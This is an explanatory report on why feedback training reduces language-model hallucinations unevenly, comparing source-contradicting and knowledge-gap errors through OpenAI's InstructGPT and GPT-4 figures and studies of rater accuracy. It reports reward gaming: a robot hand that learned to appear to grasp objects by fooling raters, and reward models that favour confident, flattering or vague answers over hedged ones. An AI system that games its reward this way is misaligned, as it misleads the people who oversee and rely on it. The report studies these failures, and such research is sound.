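# Source-contradicting and knowledge-gap errors in language models: does the kind of failure or the rater's ability to check explain uneven hallucination reduction?

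## Two kinds of hallucination and how feedback training acts on them

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. The result is nearly always fluent but sometimes wrong, and researchers call the wrong output hallucination. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), the problem first drew attention in machine summarisation and translation. The term covers two kinds of error. A model may misreport a document that the user has supplied, or it may state a falsehood about the world when no document is involved. In 2023 OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document for the company's GPT-4 model, reported a larger improvement over the previous model on document errors (29 percentage points) than on falsehoods about the world (19 points). Researchers disagree about why the two should improve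 at different rates.

### One article, three errors

Suppose that a user gives a model this short invented article and asks for a one-sentence summary that uses nothing else:

A museum in Lisbon has bought a letter by the physicist Marie Curie. The museum paid 40,000 euros for it on Tuesday at an auction in Geneva. The letter will go on display in May.

The model might answer, "A museum in Geneva has bought a letter by Marie Curie at an auction in Lisbon." This is a *source-contradicting error*, because the summary swaps the two cities in the article. Or the model might answer, "A museum in Lisbon has bought a letter by Marie Curie, who won two Nobel Prizes." This is an *unsupported addition*, because the article never mentions the prizes. Curie did win two, but the addition would be unsupported whether or not the detail were true.

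Without the article, a model asked in which year Curie won her first Nobel Prize might answer 1911, the year of her second, instead of 1903. This is an *open-domain error*, a false statement about the world made without reference to any supplied document.

Source-contradicting errors and unsupported additions together make up the *closed-domain errors*. OpenAI describes these as cases in which the user tells the model to use only the information in a given context and the model makes up extra information. This description fits additions such as the Nobel Prizes better than contradictions such as the swapped cities, but it covers both, because the article doesn't contain a museum in Geneva either. A single closed-domain error rate can therefore mix two failures that may have different causes.

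In older usage, from work on question answering, "closed-domain" can mean that a system is restricted to one subject, such as medicine or tax law. PC Gamer's *New ChatGPT bot is out, promises to hallucinate less* mistakenly used that sense to explain OpenAI's figures, and so described the model as better on "closed topics". In the sense relevant here, a question about tax law is open-domain if the model has to answer from memory, and a summary of an article is closed-domain whatever the article is about.

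Whether an answer is true also doesn't matter, at least for closed-domain errors. In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) give the example of a passage that dates Google's founding to 2001. A model that answers 1998 is right about Google, but if its task was to report the date in the passage, it has made a source-contradicting error.

Open-domain errors differ by whether the model has stored the relevant fact. What a model retains from training, rather than finds in the prompt, is its *parametric knowledge*, which is stored in its parameters, or weights. If a model dates Curie's first Nobel Prize to 1911, the error is probably a *recall failure*: the right date appears in so many texts that the model probably has it stored, and a differently worded question might produce it. The birthday of a village schoolteacher who appears in only one parish register, however, may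 not have been in the training data at all. If it wasn't and the model makes up a date, that is a *knowledge-gap error*. The model could also have declined to answer or replied "I don't know", which is *abstention*.

### Conflicting names in the literature

Most authors use other terms for these distinctions, and use them inconsistently. The most common pair is "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, applied it to summaries of BBC news articles. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document, while an extrinsic one adds material that the document does not contain. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define the terms similarly, with intrinsic output contradicting the source and extrinsic output adding to it. Yet their example of an intrinsic hallucination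 is a model naming Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, an error they measure against a "ground truth" answer.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) changed the boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination in *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests. They count every departure from the input as intrinsic, including additions, and reserve "extrinsic" for output inconsistent with the model's training data. Under these definitions, the three Curie outputs are classified as follows.

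| Output | Term used here | Maynez and colleagues | Alansari and Luqman | Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum and auction swap cities | Source-contradicting error | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic |
| "who won two Nobel Prizes" | Unsupported addition | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |
| "1911", with no article | Open-domain error | Outside the scheme | Intrinsic, going by the Dickens example | Extrinsic |

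Other papers use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" in further senses. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* uses "intrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with itself. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) combines two meanings of "extrinsic", so the text must both depart from the training data and be impossible to confirm or refute from the input. Hajji and colleagues explain "extrinsic" as "knowledge-gap" but include cases where the model has the fact and fails to retrieve it, which are recall failures in the terms used above.

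Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, attribute the confusion over terms to a change in what models do. The original two terms assumed a single source document, so researchers had to redefine or replace them once people began asking models questions without supplying one. Agnimo and colleagues point out that comparing two benchmarks therefore partly means comparing their definitions.

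The main replacement is the distinction between "faithfulness" (agreement with the supplied text) and "factuality" (agreement with the world). This pair is closer to the distinction between closed-domain and open-domain errors, but the match is loose because the same sentence can pass one test and fail the other. Bang and colleagues also object to treating factual error as a type of hallucination. Their example is a model whose training data ends in September 2023 and that names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics, although Paris has since hosted the Games. They call the answer unfactual but not hallucinated, because it agrees with the model's training data. In this report's terms, it is an open-domain error and a knowledge gap.

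Beyond terminology, researchers disagree about whether a true addition is an error. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues found no consensus on this and argued that background knowledge is welcome in a summary if it is correct, though more than 90 percent of the extrinsic hallucinations they examined were false. OpenAI's stricter definition makes no exception for true additions. The choice of definition affects how hard the checking is. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that one can often catch a contradiction by comparing output with source, while an addition often calls for outside fact-checking. That applies when the rater must decide whether the addition is true. Deciding only whether the article contains it requires reading the whole article, but no outside source.

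### From next-word prediction to human feedback

Training starts with *pretraining*. Developers run an enormous body of text through the model, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the weights so that the token which really came next becomes a little more probable. If *x* is a prompt and *y* a continuation consisting of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, the model's probability for the whole continuation is a product of such predictions:

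*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

A true sentence gains probability only to the extent that people tend to write it or sentences like it.

After pretraining, a model holds a great deal of information but is awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model, supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about governors, executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, gives the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stops. Both models had the fact but differed in how they presented it.

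Those later stages follow a recipe that OpenAI set out for its InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote *demonstrations*, or examples of good answers, for about 13,000 prompts. The model trained on these by the same next-token method as before, but the text to predict was now a good answer to a request.

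Next the contractors made *comparisons*. For each of about 33,000 prompts they ranked several model outputs from best to worst, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the *reward model*. It takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, *r*. The gap between two such numbers stands for the odds that a rater would prefer one output to the other:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

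Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of 2 means a chance of about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the actual rankings as closely as possible. When OpenAI tested reward models on raters whose rankings were not used in their training, the models picked the preferred output only about 70 percent of the time.

In the last stage, *reinforcement learning*, the language model writes answers to a further 31,000 or so prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the model from straying too far in pursuit of a high score. In simplified form, the quantity that training pushes up is

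*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)]

where π is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability that it gave before reinforcement learning began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. People do not judge the answers at this stage. Their judgment enters only through the reward model, and it enters as one number for the whole answer, with no indication of which sentence was at fault.

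*Feedback training* here means everything after pretraining: demonstrations, comparisons, and reinforcement learning against the reward model. In this process, a factual mistake can count against an answer in only a few ways. A rater who notices the mistake can rank the answer lower, and if this happens often enough, the reward model starts giving similar answers lower scores. A mistake that every rater misses has no such effect. InstructGPT's raters were supposed to mark down both kinds of error. The instructions OpenAI published, which come from its final evaluations, list both made-up details in a summary and false claims about the world under truthfulness. When producing the training data, however, raters were told to put helpfulness first.

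Human raters are no longer the only judges of a model's outputs. Lambert describes human feedback as one part of a larger set of methods that also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks with verifiable results, such as mathematics problems. A developer can also give raters a search engine or use an automatic fact-checker instead. Here, *checker* means any person or system that judges an output during training.

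### Reading from the prompt and drawing on memory

When a model produces the next token, it can use the text in front of it and the information stored in its weights. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of component. *Attention heads* move information from earlier positions in the text to the position where the model is about to write, which is how the model reads from the prompt. Some of them, called retrieval heads, specialise in bringing material from a supplied document into the answer. *Feed-forward layers* process each position separately and hold much of what the model learned in pretraining. This division is rough, since attention also helps with recall and no model could summarise the Lisbon article without stored knowledge of English. But it explains why a closed-domain task and an open-domain question might test different components. Hajji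 and colleagues use similar reasoning when they treat weak attention to the input as a likely sign that a model is relying on information in its weights.

Some evidence suggests that feedback training changes how a model uses its stored knowledge more than how much it has. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, averaged across exams, before and after training on human feedback, and concluded that its exam ability came mostly from pretraining. Lambert uses the term "elicitation" for the general idea that later training draws out abilities the pretrained model already has. He expects this to hold for light training recipes but to fit less well where developers spend heavily on reinforcement learning, as the leading laboratories now do. Multiple-choice exams also don't test whether a model can supply a fact itself or will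 admit that it doesn't know one.

### What the checker can see or what the model can do

If feedback training reduces closed-domain errors more than open-domain errors, there are two main explanations. According to the *verifiability view*, errors fall only where the rater can detect them. A rater with the Lisbon article on the screen can spot the swapped cities. A rater who sees "1911" must know the date or look it up, and may well reward a confident mistake otherwise. According to the *mechanism view*, errors fall only where the model already has the information it needs to be right. The correct cities are in the prompt, so training only has to make the model use them, but rewarding good answers will not make it produce a birthday that its weights do not contain. Recall failures are an intermediate case, because the weights do contain the fact and better training might help the model retrieve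 it.

The amount of training on each kind of task seems a weaker explanation for the uneven reduction, at least for InstructGPT. Summarisation and questions about a supplied text together accounted for under 7 percent of the prompts in its comparison data, while open questions accounted for 12.4 percent.

The two explanations have different implications for other tasks and call for different remedies. If open-domain errors persist because raters cannot detect them, similar errors should persist in any work that people find hard to judge, such as a large change to a program or a claim at the edge of scientific knowledge. The problem would grow as models took on harder work, because raters could check less of their output, and the natural remedy would be better checkers. If the errors persist because the model lacks the fact, they would not imply a similar problem in other tasks. A perfect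 checker could reward the model for abstaining, but it could not supply the missing birthday. Developers would do better to give the model documents, a search tool or more knowledge.

The two explanations make the same prediction in the Curie example, because the error that is easy to check is also the one whose answer is in the prompt. They make different predictions when the model contradicts a detail in a 300-page document, where it has the answer available but the rater will probably never find the mistake, and when the model gets wrong a fact that it never learned but any rater could look up in seconds.

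## What the early reports of uneven reduction measured

Both views try to explain figures that OpenAI published in 2022 and 2023. The figures describe models that are now several generations old, but the dispute began with them, and they are less reliable than they appear.

### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

OpenAI tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data it had kept out of training. Contractors marked whether each output contained a hallucination. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, GPT-3 made up information in 41 percent of its outputs on closed-domain tasks such as summarisation. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 on human feedback, did so in 21 percent.

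A sample in the paper's appendix shows what such a mark could cover. The prompt contains a news passage about unemployment in the United States and asks for two bullet points, one on a positive trend and one on a negative trend. GPT-3 continued the article instead, adding statistics and a quotation from an economist that are not in the passage. InstructGPT wrote two bullet points, but one of them described recent job gains as larger than in earlier months, when according to the passage they had slowed. The contractor who wrote the example answer also made an error, giving an earlier figure for jobless claims as 860,000 instead of 866,000.

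A yes-or-no mark would not distinguish GPT-3's unsupported additions from InstructGPT's contradiction. One sample cannot establish an average, but it suggests that part of the 41 percent came from a pretrained model continuing a text it should have summarised. OpenAI thought that prompts designed for InstructGPT models probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage.

Two reading tests in the InstructGPT paper support this interpretation. In SQuADv2, the model answers questions about a paragraph or replies that the answer isn't there. In DROP, it has to reason over a passage, for example by comparing numbers. OpenAI scored both from 0 to 100 by how much the words of the answer overlapped with a reference answer. When the prompt included worked examples to show GPT-3 the format, the largest GPT-3 scored 69.8 on SQuADv2 and 35.3 on DROP, while the largest InstructGPT scored 69.9 and 33.3. Feedback training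 had apparently not improved the model's reading, so the halved error rate probably owes more to InstructGPT keeping to the task.

### Errors at each stage of training

OpenAI announced the models in a January 2022 blog post, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, which gives separate results for a model trained only on demonstrations. The second row of the table below comes from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods.

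| | GPT-3 | After demonstrations | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-domain hallucinations (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

OpenAI describes these results as combined across model sizes, which may be why 17.2 percent differs from the paper's 21 percent. That description may not be accurate for every row, because the toxicity scores in the same table match the paper's scores for the largest models alone.

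On either figure, the whole improvement on closed-domain tasks came from the demonstrations. The closed-domain error rate more than doubled in the next stage, which used raters' comparisons, while the TruthfulQA score doubled. This is the reverse of the pattern the two views try to explain.

The result is awkward for the verifiability view, which predicts that closed-domain errors should have fallen most once raters' rankings were used to train the model, because raters can detect those errors. The raters could see the errors, since the hallucination rates come from contractors' own marks. A defender of the view can answer that raters may notice an error without penalising it. They were told to put helpfulness first, so a rater who spotted an addition might still have preferred the fuller summary. This answer is plausible, but it concedes that raters must care about an error as well as be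 able to detect it.

The mechanism view better explains the demonstration stage. The model imitated good answers, without any reward for its own outputs, and its closed-domain errors fell by about four-fifths. The document was in the prompt, and imitation was enough to make the model keep to it. But the document was still in the prompt during reinforcement learning, so this view does not by itself explain why these errors later rose. On this view, we can say at most that the model had the information it needed and that something in the training discouraged the model from using it.

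Some or all of the rise may have another cause, because OpenAI did not start reinforcement learning from the demonstration-only model. That model had gone through the demonstrations 16 times. The starting model had gone through them only twice, with some pretraining text mixed in. If the starting model already had an error rate near 17 percent, reinforcement learning did not increase it. OpenAI also kept training InstructGPT on pretraining text during reinforcement learning, to preserve its other abilities, and warned that this could bring back undesirable behaviour found in such text. Continuing an article, as GPT-3 did in the unemployment sample, may be one such behaviour.

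Length could matter too. Suppose that each sentence of an output has an independent probability *q* of containing made-up information. The chance that a contractor marks an output of *n* sentences is then

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 4 percent, a two-sentence output has a 7.8 percent chance of being marked for hallucination, and an output of four or five sentences has a 15 to 18 percent chance. A model that wrote four or five sentences instead of two would therefore seem to hallucinate about twice as often, even if each sentence were equally reliable. The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens for the prompts that contractors wrote themselves, so the model trained only on them may well have learned to be brief.

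The same data also make the amount of training each task received a more serious rival explanation than the counts by task type suggest. By those counts, summaries and questions about a supplied text were rarer than open questions. But contractors labelled 19.4 percent of the comparison prompts and 27.4 percent of the demonstrations as closed-domain, presumably because rewriting and extracting information often qualify as well.

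### Misconceptions and missing facts

TruthfulQA is the closest thing to an open-domain error rate for InstructGPT, but the size of the reduction depends on which score is used. The blog post's figures appear to count only answers that are both true and informative as successes. Under that score, "I have no comment" is a failure, although it is an abstention rather than a false statement. If every failure counts as an error, the error rate fell from 77.6 to 58.7 percent, or by about a quarter. Closed-domain errors fell by roughly half, so the reduction looks uneven.

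*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also reports the share of answers that are true, whether informative or not. For the largest models, with a plain question-and-answer prompt, that share rose from 28.4 percent to 51.5 percent after training on demonstrations and to 71.2 percent after reinforcement learning. False answers fell from 71.6 to 28.8 percent. That 60 percent reduction is at least as large as the reduction in closed-domain errors, so the unevenness disappears by this measure.

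However, these scores came from an automatic grader, and OpenAI credited two of TruthfulQA's creators, Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans, with pointing out that it overstated the gains from reinforcement learning. Human graders found improvements that OpenAI called small but significant, except in the smallest InstructGPT model, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. TruthfulQA's creators had also chosen some questions because GPT-3 tended to get them wrong. This favoured InstructGPT, but its improvement on the other questions was only a couple of percentage points smaller.

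TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, so even a perfect grader would not make it a test of missing knowledge. One of its questions is whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack, and another involves the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. OpenAI describes the wrong answers in the test as "statistically appealing". A model that repeats one of them was usually trained on the correction as well. Its error is closer to a recall failure than to a knowledge-gap error, since the truth is probably in its weights but it gives a more common falsehood instead. A question about the village schoolteacher's birthday would not suit this test, because it has no popular wrong answer.

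A higher TruthfulQA score is thus weak evidence that feedback training supplies facts. OpenAI suggested that the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because the training used less than 2 percent of the computing power and data used in pretraining. Similarly, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before feedback training, and much better afterwards.

Both views can explain these gains. On the mechanism view, training helped the model use knowledge it had already stored. On the verifiability view, raters could recognise a familiar myth or look it up in seconds. The gains do rule out the claim that feedback training has no effect on open-domain errors.

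### Twenty-nine points and nineteen

The uneven reduction itself was reported for GPT-4, which scored 29 points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding closed-domain errors and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones. But the versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI used for ChatGPT had already been through feedback training. The figures therefore compare two trained models and do not isolate the effect of that training on either.

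The models were also built on different pretrained models, and GPT-4's was better at both reading and recalling facts. In OpenAI's tests, the pretrained GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, against 70.0 percent for GPT-3.5. On DROP, which tests reading comprehension, it scored 80.9 against 64.1. Better pretraining probably accounts for some of both the 29-point and 19-point gains.

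OpenAI's system card also gives the gains without the starting rates. A drop of 29 percentage points removes nearly three quarters of the errors if the model began with errors in 40 percent of outputs, but just over a third if it began with 80 percent. If the closed-domain error rate started at *c* percent and the open-domain rate at *o* percent, the proportional cuts are 29/*c* and 19/*o*, which are equal when *c* is about 1.53 times *o*. The starting rates in this table are invented, but all of them fit the published gains.

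| Closed-domain errors | Open-domain errors | Proportional cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 58% → 29% | 38% → 19% | 50% and 50% |
| 40% → 11% | 50% → 31% | 73% and 38% |
| 80% → 51% | 30% → 11% | 36% and 63% |

In the first row the two errors shrink at exactly the same pace, and in the last row open-domain errors shrink faster.

One more published number narrows the range. *GPT-4*, the OpenAI web page that introduced the model, reports that GPT-4 scored 40 percent higher than GPT-3.5 on internal factuality tests. If these are the tests behind the 19 points, GPT-3.5 must have scored about 47.5 percent, since 19 is 40 percent of 47.5. Open-domain errors would then have fallen from 52.5 to 33.5 percent, a cut of 36 percent. Closed-domain errors would have had to start at about 80 percent to fall by the same proportion. Even if OpenAI had rounded the 40 percent from anywhere between 35 and 45, the starting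 rate would lie between about 70 and 88 percent.

That seems high, since the much weaker GPT-3 had a rate of 41 percent on customers' prompts. The closed-domain test for GPT-4 may have been far harder, but closed-domain errors probably did fall by the larger proportion.

The way OpenAI built the open-domain test may have exaggerated GPT-4's 19-point gain. OpenAI collected real outputs that someone had flagged as not factual, reviewed them, and established the correct facts where it could. If many of those outputs came from GPT-3.5, the test contained many questions that GPT-3.5 was known to fail, which would inflate the gain. The test also left out falsehoods that nobody noticed, and those should have declined least if the verifiability view is right.

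The closed-domain result could be too high for a different reason. OpenAI measured it partly with human evaluations and partly by having GPT-4 classify outputs as hallucinated or not. A model that classifies its own outputs may miss the kinds of errors it tends to make.

### GPT-4 as the closed-domain checker

GPT-4 also had a part in the training, which bears directly on the claim that human raters explain the difference. To reduce open-domain errors, OpenAI collected ChatGPT outputs that users had flagged as not factual, along with additional labelled comparisons for the reward model. For closed-domain errors OpenAI had GPT-4 generate comparisons in a loop:

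1. GPT-4 answered a prompt.
2. It received the prompt and its answer again, with an instruction to list every hallucination.
3. If it listed any, it rewrote the answer without them.
4. It then checked the new answer in the same way. If it found nothing, OpenAI kept the original and the rewrite as a pair, with the rewrite as the better answer. Otherwise the process repeated, up to five times.

OpenAI added these pairs to the reward model's training data, which also included ordinary human rankings, some of them presumably of summaries. But the work aimed specifically at closed-domain errors relied on a machine to check for them. The simplest form of the explanation, that people can check a summary but not a fact, therefore does not describe how OpenAI trained GPT-4.

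A broader form of the verifiability view, in which the checker can be the model itself, remains possible. GPT-4 could check a summary for the same reason a person could: it had the source. If it had run the same loop on a question about an obscure birthday, it would have had only its own memory to check against, and a model that invents a date may well accept that date when it checks. But under the mechanism view, having the source is also why the model should get the summary right in the first place. When a model checks its own output, its ability to detect an error largely coincides with its ability to avoid one, and GPT-4's figures cannot separate the two.

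The loop may also have produced a better training signal, whatever the kind of error. Its two answers differ mainly in their hallucinations, so the reward model can learn fairly directly what to penalise, whereas answers compared by a human rater may also differ in length, tone and completeness. Machine-made pairs are also easy to produce, so OpenAI could have used many more of them than human comparisons, although it gave no numbers for either. Closed-domain errors might have fallen further simply because OpenAI had more and cleaner data for training against them.

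### How firm the observation is

The best-supported finding is that InstructGPT made up less information in closed-domain tasks than GPT-3 did. The difference is large, human readers measured it, and it appears in both published versions of the figures. But the finding covers made-up information in general. OpenAI reported no separate rate for source-contradicting errors in 2022 or 2023, and its definitions focus on added information. The entire improvement could have come from fewer unsupported additions, even if InstructGPT contradicted its sources as often as GPT-3 did.

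There is much less support for the claim that feedback training reduces closed-domain errors *faster*. Whether InstructGPT's results support it depends on how one scores an uninformative answer. The evidence for GPT-4 is one sentence about the company's internal tests, which gives no starting rates or margins of error and compares models that differ in much more than their feedback training. GPT-4 probably did improve more on closed-domain tasks, but these figures don't show how much of the difference came from feedback training. An explanation that fits the figures is therefore only weakly supported by them, and testing either explanation requires later error rates or experiments that change one factor at a time.

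## The view that raters' ability to check explains the difference

The verifiability view makes claims about raters as well as error rates, and researchers have studied raters directly. The underlying worry also applies outside language models. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot hand trained on human judgments to grasp an object. The raters saw only flat images and could not tell whether the hand was moving towards the object or just into their line of sight, so it learned to do the latter. On the verifiability view, a rater who reads a false date in a fluent answer is in a similar position, because they see the answer but not the fact.

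The argument has four premises:

1. A rater who has a summary and its source can compare them in minutes and find most of the errors.
2. A rater who reads a claim about the world must already know the fact or search for it, and often does neither.
3. Raters' comparisons therefore penalise closed-domain errors reliably and plausible false facts unreliably.
4. The reward model learns what raters penalise, and reinforcement learning makes the model do less of it.

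If all four hold, feedback training should reduce closed-domain errors faster, regardless of what the model knows. The argument also applies to machine checkers such as GPT-4, but most of the evidence is about human checkers.

### Comparing a summary with its source

Even on short news articles, raters often disagree about whether a summary is faithful. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022) had three crowdworkers judge each of 100 machine-written summaries, using only workers who had passed a qualification test. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.53 for whether a summary contained any error, 0.56 for unsupported additions, and only 0.19 for source-contradicting errors.

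Raters agreed least about errors like the swapped cities in the Lisbon example, even though these look like the easiest kind to catch. Some of the disagreement may have been about classification, since a wrong name can look like either a misreading or an invention. But agreement was still only moderate on the question about errors of any kind, which required no classification.

Longer texts are harder to check. For the OpenAI paper *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues gave contractors passages of roughly 2,000 to 3,800 tokens with summaries of one aspect of each. Some summaries contained a flaw that another contractor had planted and tried to hide. The contractors had no time limit, but they found the planted flaw only 27 percent of the time, or 45 percent when they also saw criticisms written by a model. Ordinary errors are probably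 easier to find, so the 27 percent figure is pessimistic. But even in ordinary model-written summaries, contractors found something to criticise only 54 percent of the time without the model's criticisms, compared with 78 percent with them. Many of the problems they found were missing content rather than inaccuracy.

Many researchers don't have people check summaries of whole stories or scientific articles against the source. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73 percent included no human evaluation of them. It then compared two ways of rating summaries of roughly 5,200-word stories. The standard deviation of scores for the same summary averaged 18.5 points when raters gave the whole summary a single score out of 100, and 6.8 when they judged it clause by clause. Feedback training is closer to the single-score method, because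 its raters rank whole outputs.

Some errors also require expertise to see. In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) report that non-expert contractors who evaluated academic claims reached only 38 percent agreement on unsupported claims. George and Stuhlmüller also found errors in machine summaries of research abstracts, including slightly exaggerated findings and statements that confused a study's purpose with its result. They thought they would have missed many of these errors without GPT-4's criticisms.

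The premise about summaries is therefore too strong. A source lets raters check a summary, but they still miss many errors, and they miss more as the document gets longer. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used summarising an article as an example of a task that is hard to reward objectively (quoted in Willison, 2024).

### Checking a claim about the world

The premise about world facts is well supported for raters who have no help. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge claims that other people had written to mislead. Half of the claims were true, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. Crowdworkers with no evidence reached 59 percent. Those who saw ten relevant Wikipedia paragraphs reached 73 percent and took about two and a half minutes per claim.

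The ten paragraphs let participants judge a claim about the world by comparing it with a text of nearly 1,900 words. They still misjudged more than a quarter of the claims, although the paragraphs contained all the evidence needed to judge about four-fifths of the claims. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in reading and comparing, which raters of summaries also have to do.

Raters who can search for themselves do about as well. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had 475 people use online research to check 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. Individual judgments matched those of more careful raters 75.1 percent of the time, and a majority vote matched them 80.6 percent. An automatic fact-checker with a search engine reached 87.7 percent. In a later round, after the pool of raters had practised, individual accuracy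 rose to 82.7 percent. The raters also worked more slowly, at about 13 judgments an hour instead of 25, so the extra time may explain some of the gain.

Help from a machine can also cause errors. Si and colleagues found that participants who read an explanation by ChatGPT were as accurate overall as those who read the Wikipedia paragraphs, and more than twice as fast. But when the explanation was wrong, their accuracy fell to 35 percent, well below what guessing would achieve. Jain and colleagues found something similar on the sentences their fact-checker was least certain about. Quotations from web pages improved raters' accuracy, but when the display also showed the machine's reasoning and verdict, raters did worse on sentences the machine had misjudged.

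Raters have little difficulty detecting errors when they have the correct answer. For *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition on detecting hallucinations, two annotators compared answers from 17 models with verified answers and supporting evidence. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, another scale on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model, far higher than the agreement on news summaries. The tasks differ, and two annotators can agree and both be wrong, but the result supports the verifiability view's central claim that open-domain errors are hard to detect because raters lack information that a developer can supply.

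### The same raters on both errors

These studies used different tasks and people, so their accuracy figures are hard to compare across the two kinds of error. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had the same crowdworkers check for both kinds. Models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions from specifications and answered how-to questions. The crowdworkers marked whether each output misrepresented information in the prompt, which is close to a source-contradicting error, and whether it contained a false claim about the world. For the second question, they were told to consult Wikipedia or Google.

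The three researchers also marked a sample of 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. To test the effect of tone, they gave some models a hidden instruction to sound either uncertain or authoritative. The table shows the percentage of outputs marked as containing each error, excluding refusals.

| Tone of output | Misrepresents the prompt: crowdworkers | Misrepresents the prompt: researchers | False about the world: crowdworkers | False about the world: researchers |
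|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 8.5 | 14.6 | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Default | 5.0 | 15.2 | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Authoritative | 2.6 | 19.3 | 2.2 | 24.6 |

With the default tone, crowdworkers reported prompt errors about a third as often as the researchers did, and factual errors about a fifth as often. The verifiability view predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference is small, and each of the researchers' figures is based on only about 60 outputs. With the uncertain tone, the two ratios were almost the same. Crowdworkers under-reported both kinds of error by a wide margin, which fits poorly with the claim that raters reliably notice prompt errors but not factual ones.

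Lack of time may explain much of this. The crowdworkers earned 60 pence for each pair of outputs, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read a prompt and two responses and look for seven kinds of error. Few could have looked up many facts, whatever the instructions said.

Tone had a larger effect than the kind of error. The researchers found false claims about twice as often in authoritative outputs as in uncertain ones, but the crowdworkers marked them less than a third as often in the authoritative outputs. The crowdworkers also got the order backwards for prompt errors, even though they had the evidence in front of them. Having a source therefore does not stop confident wording from misleading raters, at least when they are working quickly.

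Readers may be judging accuracy by the quality of the writing instead of checking the facts. In a survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58 percent of the people who had encountered hallucinations named poor content quality as the main sign, which a well-written falsehood would not show. However, these were ordinary users, and paid raters with clear instructions may do better.

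### From noticing an error to penalising it

A rater who notices an error may still prefer the answer that contains it. Hosking and colleagues asked a separate group to score the overall quality of outputs from 1 to 5, and estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing to answer lowered it most. False claims and misrepresented prompts had much smaller effects, and more assertive outputs tended to score higher (correlation 0.68). Raters could therefore prefer a confident invention to an admission of ignorance, even if they doubted the invention.

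The weight that raters give to errors can vary. When the crowdworkers who had searched for errors also gave an overall score, their scores tracked the errors more closely than the separate group's scores did. A developer could increase this weight by asking raters to check for mistakes before they choose. InstructGPT's instructions, which put helpfulness first, probably reduced it.

Reward models do learn biases of this kind. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested them on wrong answers with and without an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure", and every model scored the unhedged version higher. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favoured answers that agree with the user about as much as people did, but favoured jargon and vague statements considerably more. Some faults in the reward therefore arise when the reward model generalises from raters' choices, and better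 checking by raters might not remove them.

### Random mistakes and systematic approval

Feedback training can reduce both kinds of error even if raters miss most of them, because a missed error does little harm unless raters also tend to prefer the answer that contains it.

Suppose that raters compare a true answer with a false one. Let *d* be the chance that a rater detects the falsehood and so chooses the true answer. If the rater doesn't detect it, let *b* be the chance of choosing the false answer anyway, because of its tone, length or plausibility. Then

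P(rater prefers the true answer) = *d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *b*)

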